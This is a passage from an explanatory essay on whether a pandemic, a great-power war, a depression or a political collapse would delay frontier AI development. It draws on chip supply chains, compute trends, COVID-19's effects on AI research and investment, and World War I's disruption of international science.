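# Would a pandemic, war, depression or political collapse derail AI development?

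## What does AI development depend on, and what would count as derailing it?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of a given time and the work that produces them. In 2026 a few companies lead that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. To train a model, a company runs a learning program on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers then try changes to the program, keep the ones that help and train again, usually on more chips. They call the computing power used for this work "compute".

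Many forecasters expect AI development to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the thinking work people do. They often estimate when AGI will arrive by extending recent trends. Those trends could be broken by a large enough crisis from outside the industry, such as a pandemic, a war between great powers, a nuclear war, a depression or the collapse of a state that leads in science. How much such a crisis would harm AI development depends on which supplies it cuts, who else could provide them and how many years that would take.

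### The inputs

New chips are probably the hardest input to replace. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, reported $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue in November 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. But Nvidia owns no chip factories and relies mainly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the market for making chips designed by other firms at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. Taiwan's share is even higher for the most advanced chips.

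No rival could step in quickly. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to the trade site SemiWiki. More money doesn't shorten this by much. In its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said it planned to spend close to $56 billion over the year, yet Wei still called supply "very tight". The company's second Arizona fab was already built by then, but volume production there starts only in the second half of 2027.

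An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips that only a few firms make, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Neither is fully separate from the fabs. TSMC listed the bottom layer of high-bandwidth memory stacks among the products competing for its 3-nanometre capacity, and Counterpoint Research reported that AI demand was also outpacing the supply of advanced packaging.

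Installed compute is the stock of AI chips already running in data centres. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. In a separate dataset, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute. Compute is less concentrated by site than by owner. Amazon's Indiana campus, a large site, held around 500,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 3% of those running.

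Electricity comes from many more suppliers than chips do. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) estimates that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. OpenAI's data centres went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company figures collected by Epoch AI. New power stations and grid connections commonly take years. Installing chips in a building that already has power takes far less time. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported that this took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

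AI development also depends on money. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, and notes that it already takes up most of the leading cloud companies' operating profits. Some of the industry's suppliers are also its investors. FORSMILE reported that when Anthropic sold about $93.5 billion of shares to the public in November 2026, it placed another $26 billion or so privately with seven firms, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC. A slump in the chip industry would therefore also hurt one of its customers' sources of capital. Lost funding has no fixed replacement time. A board can cut a budget within a quarter and restore it as fast, but any fabs not ordered in the meantime would take years to build.

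Researchers are few and expensive, but the companies have been hiring very quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, at least half the staff at the end of each year had joined that year. The counts cover all employees, so they may overstate the growth in researchers. This suggests that a company could replace many of the people it lost, if enough trained people remained elsewhere. Training new researchers from scratch takes most of a decade.

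AI development depends on the exchange of ideas, the one input nobody can stockpile. Language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and every major developer adopted. A closed border or a secrecy order can keep the next such paper from reaching other developers without affecting any laboratory's chips or staff.

### Losing new chips and losing old ones

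A blockade that stops the chip fabs and a strike that destroys data centres would cause very different losses. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. If a strike destroyed all of it, fabs working at the 2025 rate could replace it in eighteen months.

In the table, the stock is 100 when the crisis starts. The middle row uses a failure rate of 9% a year, which Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware worked out from faults during 54 days of a Meta training run. The bottom row ignores failures and assumes that fabs, buildings and power all survive.

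| | At the crisis | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis, stock triples each year | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| No new chips, 9% of old ones fail each year | 100 | 91 | 83 |
| All old chips lost, new ones arrive at the 2025 rate | 0 | 67 | 133 |

If supply stops, developers keep nearly all of their existing stock but can't add to it. Losing the stock while supply continues would leave them worse off than this on the first day, but better off after two years.

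Shilov also reported that an unnamed Google architect expected existing chips to last only one to three years. The American supercomputer Summit suggests they could last longer. It ran more than 27,000 Nvidia chips from 2018 to 2024, and Sean Goedecke found no sign that its operators had to buy a second set. Accountants often assume shorter lives than this because better chips keep arriving, which would no longer happen if supply stopped. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) gives AI chips five to ten years of physical life but three to five of economic life, partly for this reason. As Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains, an old chip becomes worthless once its power and cooling cost more than its output sells for. With no new chips on the market, that output would sell for more, and owners would have a strong reason to run the old chips until they broke.

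The leading developers could also increase their compute without any new chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they, or a government acting for them, took over the rest, their compute would rise five- to sevenfold. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the takeover would equal a little over one year of normal growth, but it would leave no AI compute for anyone else.

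### Progress without new chips

AI improves partly through more compute and partly through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same performance with less compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, reaching the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took about 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019. The yearly rate for recent models is not well known. Most of the estimates they collected have the compute needed falling by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range that goes up to 60.

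None of this requires new chips. Researchers find better methods by running experiments on the machines they already have. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90% of its research compute on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its models.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by about 3, which multiply to 13.5. If compute stopped growing, the factor of 3 would remain, which is 42% of the normal pace on the logarithmic scale usually used for this kind of growth. By this rough calculation, two years without new chips would delay progress by about fourteen months. If algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 10 a year instead, the delay would be nine or ten months.

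This assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate when compute stands still, and there is real evidence against that. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main inventions of recent years. Most of the inventions reduced the compute needed by a modest, fixed factor, but the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the older design it replaced to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When the researchers extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage came to about 350 times. They estimate that the transformer and one other scale-dependent change (a better rule for splitting compute between model size and data) account for 88% of the gains up to 2023, measured in logarithms. Much of the progress that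 seemed to come from a series of new ideas therefore came from using the transformer with larger training budgets. If this is still true, freezing compute would also stop most algorithmic progress, and two years without additional chips would delay AI development by nearly two years.

That is probably too pessimistic. The largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is tiny by frontier standards, so the figure of 350 rests on a very long extrapolation. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out the later shift to models that reason at length before answering, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves the question of scale to future work. For now, ten months to two years is a fair range for the delay a two-year stop would cause.

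AI systems that do AI research could lower the cost further, since better models would find ways to get more out of the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether this loop can already sustain an acceleration by itself. They calculate that this would require each one-point gain on an index of AI capability to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual effect is 9% and rising.

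### Halt, delay, redirection

A crisis could halt, delay or redirect AI development, and these outcomes are easy to confuse. In a halt, frontier development stops. For example, a war might wreck the power grids of every country with a large data centre, so that the surviving engineers work on water pumps and nobody trains a frontier model for fifteen years. In a delay, the work continues but reaches its milestones later. A banking crash might halve chip orders for two years, so that a model due in 2029 appears in 2030. In a redirection, different people do the work, or they do it in another place or for another purpose. The government of a blockaded country might take over its two largest AI companies and move their staff from office software to drone control. The models may improve as fast as before, or faster.

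An outside event derails AI development if it pushes a stated milestone past a stated date. Suppose AGI would arrive at date *m* if nothing went wrong, and the forecast is that it will arrive by date *T*. The forecast then has slack of *T* − *m*, and an event that strikes before *m* derails it if the resulting delay is longer than that slack.

Suppose AGI would arrive in the middle of 2028, but a war in 2027 delays it by two years, to the middle of 2030. The war derails a forecast of AGI by the end of 2028, because that forecast had only six months of slack. A forecast of AGI by the end of 2045 still comes true, because it had seventeen and a half years of slack. A distant deadline can also leave too little slack. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in the middle of 2044, a two-year delay would derail the 2045 forecast too.

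### The time a crisis has to strike

AI is advancing fast in late 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of each other, and the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from those three companies and Meta since January. On OpenAI's own test of the chemistry behind new drugs, its November model scored 84.5%, up from 58.2% for a model it released in July. Yet forecasts of AGI differ by decades. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has AI overtaking people in 2027. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation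 until 2116. The two questions sound almost alike, so part of the spread comes from wording and definitions.

The spread matters because a crisis is more likely to occur over a longer period. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance that an event strikes in a given year if it hasn't struck yet, is 2%, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one event is then about 4% over 2027 and 2028, and about 32% from 2027 through 2045. To derail AI development, an event would also have to cause a delay longer than the slack.

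## What did COVID-19 do to AI research, and would a deadlier pandemic do the same?

COVID-19 is the only pandemic so far to have struck while companies were training large AI models. In the spring of 2020 governments closed offices, universities and borders across much of the world, and the global economy shrank by about 3% that year. Investors still put more money into AI, researchers posted more papers, and OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that led to ChatGPT. The pandemic probably delayed AI by no more than a few months, if at all.

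We can learn a fair amount from that about pandemics like COVID-19, but much less about one like the 1918 influenza, which killed roughly ten times as large a share of the world's population, including many people of working age.

### Investment

The usual evidence that AI did well during the pandemic comes from *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Total investment in AI rose by 40% in 2020, from just under $49 billion to $67.9 billion. Stanford HAI's *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021) puts the previous year's growth at about 12%, so the growth rate seems to have more than tripled in 2020.

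Most of the extra money came from companies buying other companies. Acquisitions rose by 121.7%, and Stanford HAI names two of the big ones, Nvidia's purchase of the networking equipment maker Mellanox and Capgemini's purchase of the engineering consultancy Altran. Both buyers had announced those deals in 2019, before the virus appeared. Nvidia paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, more than a third of the year's total increase. Private investment, which goes to startups, grew by only 9.3%, compared with 5.7% the year before.

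Although private AI investment rose 9.3% overall, investment outside drug discovery and cancer fell by roughly a fifth. Private investors put $13.8 billion into AI for drug discovery and cancer, about 4.5 times as much as in 2019. That was an increase of over $10 billion, while private AI investment as a whole rose by about $3.5 billion. The estimate for all other AI comes from subtraction and is rough because the categories may overlap. This looks more like redirection, in the terms of the previous section, than like an industry the pandemic left alone.

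The investment totals are also provisional, because Stanford's data supplier, NetBase Quid, keeps adding companies to its database and revising past years upwards. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) puts investment in 2020 at more than twice the figure in the 2021 edition.

| Total AI investment, $ billion | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
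| 2021 edition | | just under 49 | 67.9 | | |
| 2023 edition | 79.6 | 95.6 | 146.7 | 276.1 | 189.6 |

Both editions show investment growth speeding up in 2020, though by different amounts. In the 2023 edition, investment grew by 20% in 2019, 54% in 2020 and 88% in 2021. Mixing the editions, with 2019 taken from the bottom row and 2020 from the top row, would instead show a fall of 29%.

### Hiring

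Stanford's statements about AI hiring seem to contradict each other. *The 2021 AI Index* (2021), Stanford HAI's announcement of its AI Index report, reports the "first drop in AI hiring ever" in the United States, but the report itself shows AI hiring growing in all 14 countries it covers.

The reported fall in AI job advertisements and rise in AI hiring come from different data. The analytics firm Burning Glass collects job advertisements from some 45,000 websites. It found that American employers advertised 325,724 AI jobs in 2019 and 300,999 in 2020, a drop of 7.6%. Stanford HAI gives the drop as 8.2%, but it seems to have divided by the 2020 figure instead of the 2019 one. The AI share of all American job advertisements also fell, for the first time in six years. The rise in hiring comes from LinkedIn, which divides the number of members with AI skills who start a new job by its total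 membership. Employers can advertise less and still hire more, for instance by filling old vacancies or recruiting people they already know.

According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), the AI share of American job advertisements rose again in 2021 after a one-year dip. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist on the AI Index steering committee, had suggested that the dip came from American AI hiring maturing, but a dip that short looks more like an effect of the pandemic than the end of a growth phase.

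Businesses that use AI also reported mixed effects. In a McKinsey survey cited by Stanford HAI, half of respondents said the pandemic had not affected their AI investment, 27% said they had increased it, and just under a quarter said they had cut it. The survey found no increase in the share of companies using AI, which had grown rapidly in previous years.

### Papers and models

Conference attendance is the least useful of the 2020 statistics. Attendance at nine large AI conferences almost doubled, but only because they had moved online, where attending was cheap. One of them kept its talks online for three months and counted everyone who watched as an attendee.

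Research papers are a better measure, provided we can estimate how many would have appeared without the virus. Casey, Mandel and Ray (2021) did this in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on academic productivity*. They counted the papers posted each month from 2015 to 2019 on arXiv, a server where scientists share work before peer review, and extended the trend into 2020 as a straight line plus a seasonal pattern. For computer science, this predicted 51,673 papers, give or take 4,047. Computer scientists posted 54,808, which is 6% more than predicted but within the margin of error.

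The method can detect a large change. Experimental particle physicists, who depend on shared laboratories, posted 615 papers, compared with a forecast of 818. Quantitative biologists posted about 50% more papers than the year before, and papers on COVID-19 account for the rise.

A small loss in computer science could still have gone unnoticed. At the upper end of the forecast (two standard deviations above the middle), computer scientists would have posted nearly 60,000 papers, and the actual number would be 8% short. With the field growing by 24% a year, that is a delay of almost five months. The forecast could hide a larger loss because it was a straight line, which tends to undershoot compounding growth like that of computer science. Casey and colleagues also note that many 2020 papers reported work from 2019, and they expected the full effect to show up later.

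The famous AI systems of 2020 owe a lot to work from before the pandemic. OpenAI published GPT-3 in late May 2020, eleven weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Microsoft had announced the computer it built for OpenAI, with 10,000 graphics chips, nine days earlier. The chips, the money and most of the research must have been in place before people began working from home. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a somewhat better test of the pandemic's effect. DeepMind had won the field's main contest with an earlier version in 2018 and had been redesigning it since. But the next contest ran from May to August 2020, so the team finished the new version and made its winning predictions during the British lockdown.

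Models started after March 2020 are more informative. In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) gathered training figures for 123 notable systems and found that the compute used to train the largest ones doubled about every ten months from late 2015 to early 2022. But they fitted a single trend to the whole period using only 16 models, and the doubling time could plausibly be anything from 8 to 17 months, so a pause of a few months in 2020 would not stand out. Growth had also looked slow before the pandemic. GPT-3 took only about 1.5 times as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017.

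### What scientists lost

Early in the pandemic, scientists in many other fields lost more research time than computer scientists did. *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) reports a mid-April 2020 survey of about 4,500 heads of research groups in the United States and Europe. Their average working week had shrunk from 61.4 hours to 54.4, and their research time had fallen by 24.4%. Biochemists, biologists and chemists lost 30 to 40% of their research time. Computer scientists, mathematicians, statisticians and economists were among those who lost the least.

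How much time scientists lost depended on their home life as well as their field. Those with a child under five lost an extra 15.8% of their research time, other things being equal. Building closures seem to have mattered less, since 91% of respondents worked at an institution that had closed to most staff, yet 18% of them were working longer hours than before.

By January 2021 most of the lost hours had come back. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, repeated the survey and found people working only 2.2 hours a week less than before the pandemic. (The two surveys are better at measuring changes than levels. The supplement to the preprint, *Loss of New Ideas* (2021), puts the average week in April 2020 at 44 hours, ten fewer than Myers and colleagues do, but agrees on a fall of about seven.)

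The number of new projects had not recovered. Scientists who did no research on COVID-19 started 36% fewer projects in 2020 than in 2019, a drop of about one each from the usual three a year. The share of all respondents who started no new projects rose from 9% to 27%. The decline was about the same in almost every field, including computer science. Gao and colleagues suspect that scientists had fewer of the chance meetings that lead to projects. They also found that the share of first-time co-authorships fell by about 5% on papers unrelated to COVID-19.

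These findings may not apply well to frontier AI, because both surveys covered universities and other non-profit institutions, while the largest models came from companies. Only about 1% of the people whom Myers and colleagues emailed gave full answers, and those whose work was most disrupted may have been more likely to reply. Frontier developers in 2020 also needed new ideas less than most scientists did, since they already had the transformer and were mostly making it bigger. Still, an idea that was missed in 2020 could have slowed progress in 2023 or later without anyone knowing.

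The losses were easier to see in medicine. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2021) compared topics close to COVID-19 with more distant ones and found that the distant ones lost funding, while journals published fewer clinical trials unrelated to the disease. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Researchers in 2020* cites a survey at a large British institute where researchers expected a delay of six months to their own work but nearly a year and a half to major advances for patients, because projects depend on one another. These were guesses made in the middle of a crisis, but they suggest that losing six months of work may set a field back by more than six months.

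### The chip shortage

The pandemic's largest effect on computing hardware was a chip shortage that came late and began, unexpectedly, with carmakers. They cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020 because they expected sales to collapse. At the same time, people bought laptops, monitors and game consoles for the lockdowns, and chip factories used the spare capacity to supply those products. When car sales recovered within months, carmakers had to wait behind other customers. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the chip shortage would cut vehicle production that year by 7.7 million. Supplies of some products stayed tight into 2023.

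Several factory disruptions made the shortage worse. In February 2021 a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, and the factory took more than a month to return to normal. In March a fire damaged a Japanese plant belonging to Renesas, a big supplier of car chips. Later that year, COVID-19 outbreaks closed plants in Malaysia, where manufacturers package and test about an eighth of the world's chips.

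But chipmakers sold more during the shortage, in 2021, than in any year before, with revenue up by 26%. The worst shortages were of cheap, older types of chip, which manufacturers had little reason to build new factories for. AI developers wanted the newest types and could outbid most other customers. Nvidia's revenue from data centres grew by 58% in the year to January 2022. Chip factories hardly stopped, so the shortage is poor evidence for what would happen to AI if they did.

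### Why AI got through

The simplest explanation is that AI researchers could work from home. They were already running their experiments over the internet on computers in distant buildings, and the survey results for computer scientists fit this explanation well.

The pandemic also increased demand for the products of companies that were funding AI research. Office workers and schools moved to video calls and online software, and Microsoft's cloud business grew by about half in 2020. These companies therefore had more money in a year when airlines and hotels were going bankrupt.

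Borrowing was also very cheap. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero in March 2020 and kept it there for two years. When it raised rates in 2022, total AI investment fell by 31%, the first fall in Stanford HAI's data, which begin in 2013. That timing suggests that low rates, rather than any strength particular to AI, explain a good part of the boom. The fall did not visibly slow OpenAI, the leading developer, which finished training GPT-4 and released ChatGPT that year. The 40% rise in investment in 2020 is therefore not much evidence that the leading developers sped up.

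Most of the statistics above only compare 2020 with 2019, not with a 2020 without COVID-19. AI was growing so fast that it could have lost several months and still beaten the year before. The forecast of paper numbers is the only real attempt to allow for this growth, and as calculated above, it leaves room for a delay of almost five months. Computer scientists lost less time than chemists did, which also suggests that AI research fared well, but only relative to chemistry. The evidence does rule out a halt, or a delay of a year or more.

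### At the death rate of 1918

The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2% of the world's population. *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020) puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza at about 2% of the world's population, which would be some 165 million people today. COVID-19 killed mainly old people, whereas the 1918 virus was unusually deadly to people between 20 and 40, the age of most AI researchers and factory technicians.

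Even so, the deaths alone would probably not slow AI companies much. At the rate frontier companies hired between 2023 and 2025, replacing 2% of their staff would take less than two weeks. Losing a few leading researchers could matter more than this suggests.

Absence is the bigger problem, because for each person who dies many more are ill, looking after relatives or too frightened to come in. In October 1918 Philadelphia's telephone company announced that influenza had kept away 27% of its operators and asked the public to make only essential calls. In 2006 American government planners assumed that as many as 40% of workers might stay away in the worst weeks of a pandemic, and told businesses to prepare for that. Fear is especially hard to predict. In *Local Public Health Workers' Perceptions Toward Responding to an Influenza Pandemic* (Balicer, Omer and colleagues, 2006), nearly half of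 the health department staff surveyed in Maryland said they would probably not report for work.

In 2020 people turned up for work far more reliably than that. Chen, Glymour and colleagues (2021) studied excess deaths among working-age Californians and found that, in the first eight months of the pandemic, deaths rose by 39% among food and farm workers, 28% in transport and logistics, and 23% in manufacturing. These people mostly kept working, but their extra risk of dying was still well below one in a thousand. The main unknown is whether they would have accepted a risk twenty times higher, and no survey or wage figure from 2020 can settle that.

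Chip fabs would need such people. Machines carry the silicon wafers around, but engineers have to maintain hundreds of delicate tools, and they can't do most of that work from home. Outbreaks can also disrupt other parts of the chip supply chain. In June 2021, an outbreak among migrant workers at King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese firm that tests chips for other companies, led it to stop production for two days and then keep about 2,000 of its roughly 7,000 workers away for two weeks. It expected to lose around a third of that month's output. But a state that regards chips as vital can do a lot to keep a fab staffed. With the government's help, the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory kept its factory in Wuhan running through the first and strictest COVID-19 lockdown.

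Power plants and grids need only a few control-room staff, who can be isolated. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator had 37 staff living at its control centres. Repair crews and fuel deliveries are harder to protect. Fabs can't tolerate even a short power failure, and Samsung's fab in Austin lost a month of production after one. A grid that was merely less reliable than usual would therefore reduce the supply of chips.

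Transport is another weakness. A fab uses gases, chemicals and spare parts from many countries, and before 2020 about half of all air freight travelled in the holds of passenger aircraft. When passengers stopped flying, airlines flew some of those aircraft with only cargo. Such workarounds would be harder in a deadlier pandemic, with pilots, dockers and lorry drivers falling ill at the same time.

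Construction would suffer most, because it needs large crews working close together and can usually be postponed. In 2020, Boston stopped nearly all building work for about two months because of a disease far milder than the 1918 flu. A similar halt would matter much more to AI now, because its growth in 2026 depends on a constant supply of new data centres, power connections and chip factories, while GPT-3 needed only one computer that already existed.

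### How long the delay might be

The 1918 influenza did less economic damage than its death toll would suggest. Barro, Ursúa and Weng estimate that it cut output in a typical country by about 6%. Velde (2020), in *What Happened to the US Economy During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?*, found that American industrial production fell sharply but recovered within months. In any one city, the worst of the pandemic usually passed within weeks. The First World War ended during the worst wave, so the economic effects of the pandemic and the war's end are hard to separate.

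Suppose a similar pandemic today halved the output of AI chips for three months. If the stock of chips normally triples in a year, a stock of 100 would grow to 275 instead of 300, a delay of about one month. Halving output for a whole year would cause a delay of four to five months, and stopping it for a year would cause a delay of a year. These estimates assume that growth then resumes at its old pace. If work on new fabs and power stations had also stopped, growth would resume more slowly and the delay could easily double. Better methods would make up part of the loss.

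A repeat of 1918 would plausibly delay AI by a few months to about a year. That would make forecasts with little margin for delay wrong, but most others could still be right. Governments might also take over some of the computing power, as the American government and its partners did on a small scale in March 2020, when they pooled supercomputers for research on the virus.

There is no useful evidence on how a pandemic much worse than 1918's would affect AI development. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but most Europeans then were farmers who could grow their own food. No industrial society has lost a tenth of its workers to disease within a year. The chip supply chain has many steps that only one or two companies can perform, and each of those companies relies on a few thousand specialists, so losing a tenth of workers could cut chip output by much more than a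 tenth. Output might also fall by less, if armies and governments put keeping the fabs open ahead of nearly everything else. A delay of several years is quite possible in such a pandemic, and a halt can't be excluded, but any precise estimate would be a guess.

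## What did the two world wars do to science?

COVID-19 mostly kept scientists away from their work. The two world wars did this too, but governments also gave scientists new problems to work on, cut them off from colleagues abroad and sometimes moved them to another country.

Wartime statistics are easy to misread. If the physicists at one university published half as many papers in 1943 as in 1938, they may have done less research, but they may also have done plenty of secret research on radar, or the best of them may have emigrated and published elsewhere. Science as a whole shrinks only in the first case, because secret work changes what people discover and emigration changes where they discover it.

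The First World War lowered the output of many academic scientists, partly because they could no longer read each other's work. The Second also reduced ordinary academic research, but its more lasting effect was to move research towards military technology and the United States.

### How the First World War split science

By 1914 science had become very international. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this sudden break to study how much scientists depend on recent work from abroad. It treats the break as a natural experiment, meaning an event that affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

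The First World War divided the main scientific countries into the Allies (Britain, France, later the United States, and some smaller countries) and the Central Powers (mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary). Allied scientists lost touch with Germany, the strongest scientific country in the world, which had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. German scientists lost touch with Britain and France, which had won about 35% between them.

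The split between Allied and German scientists outlasted the war. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. After the war, Allied scientists set up an International Research Council that shut their former enemies out of international bodies. Organisers barred Germans from every international conference in 1919 and from about half of them in 1925, and the boycott formally ended only in June 1926.

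Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on reading using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each journal issue when it arrived. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to reach Harvard. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in 1923 it still took around 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27.

Scientists also cited much less of the other camp's new work. Relative to the share of references going to research from home, the share going to the other camp's recent research fell by 22 percentage points, a drop of about 85% from its pre-war level. References to the other camp's pre-war papers did not fall, so most scientists had probably just not seen the new ones. If they had been acting out of spite, they would presumably have stopped citing the old papers too.

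### What the split cost

To find out whether this harmed research, Iaria and colleagues counted the yearly output, from 1905 to 1930, of 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914. To see where each field in each country had been getting its best ideas, they counted how often pre-war authors cited frontier papers from home, from friendly countries and from the other camp. They defined frontier papers as the top 1% in a field, ranked by all the citations they have received up to the present. Among American biochemists, 32% of citations to frontier papers went to the other camp, mostly to Germany. For American biologists the figure was 6%.

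The researchers then compared how output changed after 1914 for scientists who had relied on research from the other camp and those who had relied on research from their own country. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all scientists alike, such as losing students to the army.

The researchers began by counting papers in 160 leading journals. Citations would normally show how important those papers were, but the war had distorted them, so they added three other measures. They identified papers that led to Nobel nominations, a process run in neutral Sweden. They counted new words in paper titles as a sign of new scientific concepts. Finally, they searched 2.5 million American patents for those words. The physicist Albert Hull, for example, put the word "magnetron" in a title in 1923, and it later appeared more than 9,500 times in patents.

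The table applies their estimates to American biochemists, compared with American biologists, after 1914. A standard deviation here measures how much scientists in the same field normally differ from each other.

| Yearly output per scientist | Extra loss for biochemists |
|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals | 0.10 standard deviations (0.15 papers, or 33%) |
| Papers that led to a Nobel nomination | 0.001 papers, about as many as before the war |
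| New scientific words | 0.07 standard deviations |
| Use of those words in patents 15 to 30 years later | 0.05 standard deviations |

If the biochemists had lost a third of their papers every year from 1915 to 1930, they would have lost about five years' work. Italian physicists, who had relied on the other camp more than almost anyone, lost 55% of their papers relative to a field that took all its frontier knowledge from home. The Nobel figure, which suggests a total collapse, is weak evidence because it rests on only 234 nominees and on numbers rounded to a single digit.

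Losing the very best papers seems to have done most of the damage. When Iaria and colleagues widened the frontier from the top 1% of papers to the top 3%, the estimated loss for the same degree of reliance fell by more than half, from 1.73 standard deviations to 0.78. With the top 5% it fell to 0.38. (These figures describe an imaginary field that took all its references from the other camp's frontier instead of its own, so they are far larger than any real loss.)

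The top 3% contains more papers than the top 1%, and authors cited the other camp's top 3% a little over twice as often as its top 1%. If we multiply how often they cited each group by the estimated effect, the average loss is almost the same under both definitions. We would expect this if losing access to the top 1% did nearly all the harm and losing the papers just below it did little. But we would also expect it if the fields that relied most on the top 1% also relied most on the top 3%, and then we could hardly distinguish the two explanations with this data.

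Scientists who had published more than the median in their field before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as those who had published less. The less productive half lost a larger share of their output, but they had published very little before the war.

The main result survives several checks. It hardly changes if the researchers leave out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, or allow for combat and war deaths in each country. The same break appears among American scientists alone, who were far from the fighting. With only 11 fields to compare, though, it falls just short of statistical significance. The evidence is weaker on whether losing the enemy's research was worse than losing foreign research in general. Scientists who had relied on research from friendly countries seem to have lost about half as much, but the difference could be due to chance.

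By 1930, four years after the boycott ended, the scientists who had relied on the other camp's research had still not caught up. They had partly resumed citing foreign work by then, so lack of access to papers can't be the whole explanation. They may have lost students, collaborators or a sense of which problems were worth pursuing.

All these estimates measure differences between groups of scientists, so they can't be used to work out how much science the world lost. Average output fell during the war and the boycott, but the method is designed to remove any decline shared by all the groups.

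The boycott years were also among the best in the history of physics. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger worked out quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, when many conferences still excluded Germans. Ideas could travel through neutral countries, whose scientists cited foreign work as before. Niels Bohr came from neutral Denmark to lecture at Göttingen in 1922, and Heisenberg was in the audience. So disrupting the exchange of ideas can make many scientists less productive without preventing a breakthrough, if the few people most important to it stay in touch.

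### Fewer papers in the Second World War

Published science shrank again in the Second World War. *Chemical Abstracts*, an American publication that summarised chemistry papers from around the world, carried roughly half as many summaries in 1945 as in 1939. The *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, was a fraction of its pre-war size by 1945. Its German counterpart, the *Zeitschrift für Physik*, stopped appearing near the end of the war and resumed only in the late 1940s.

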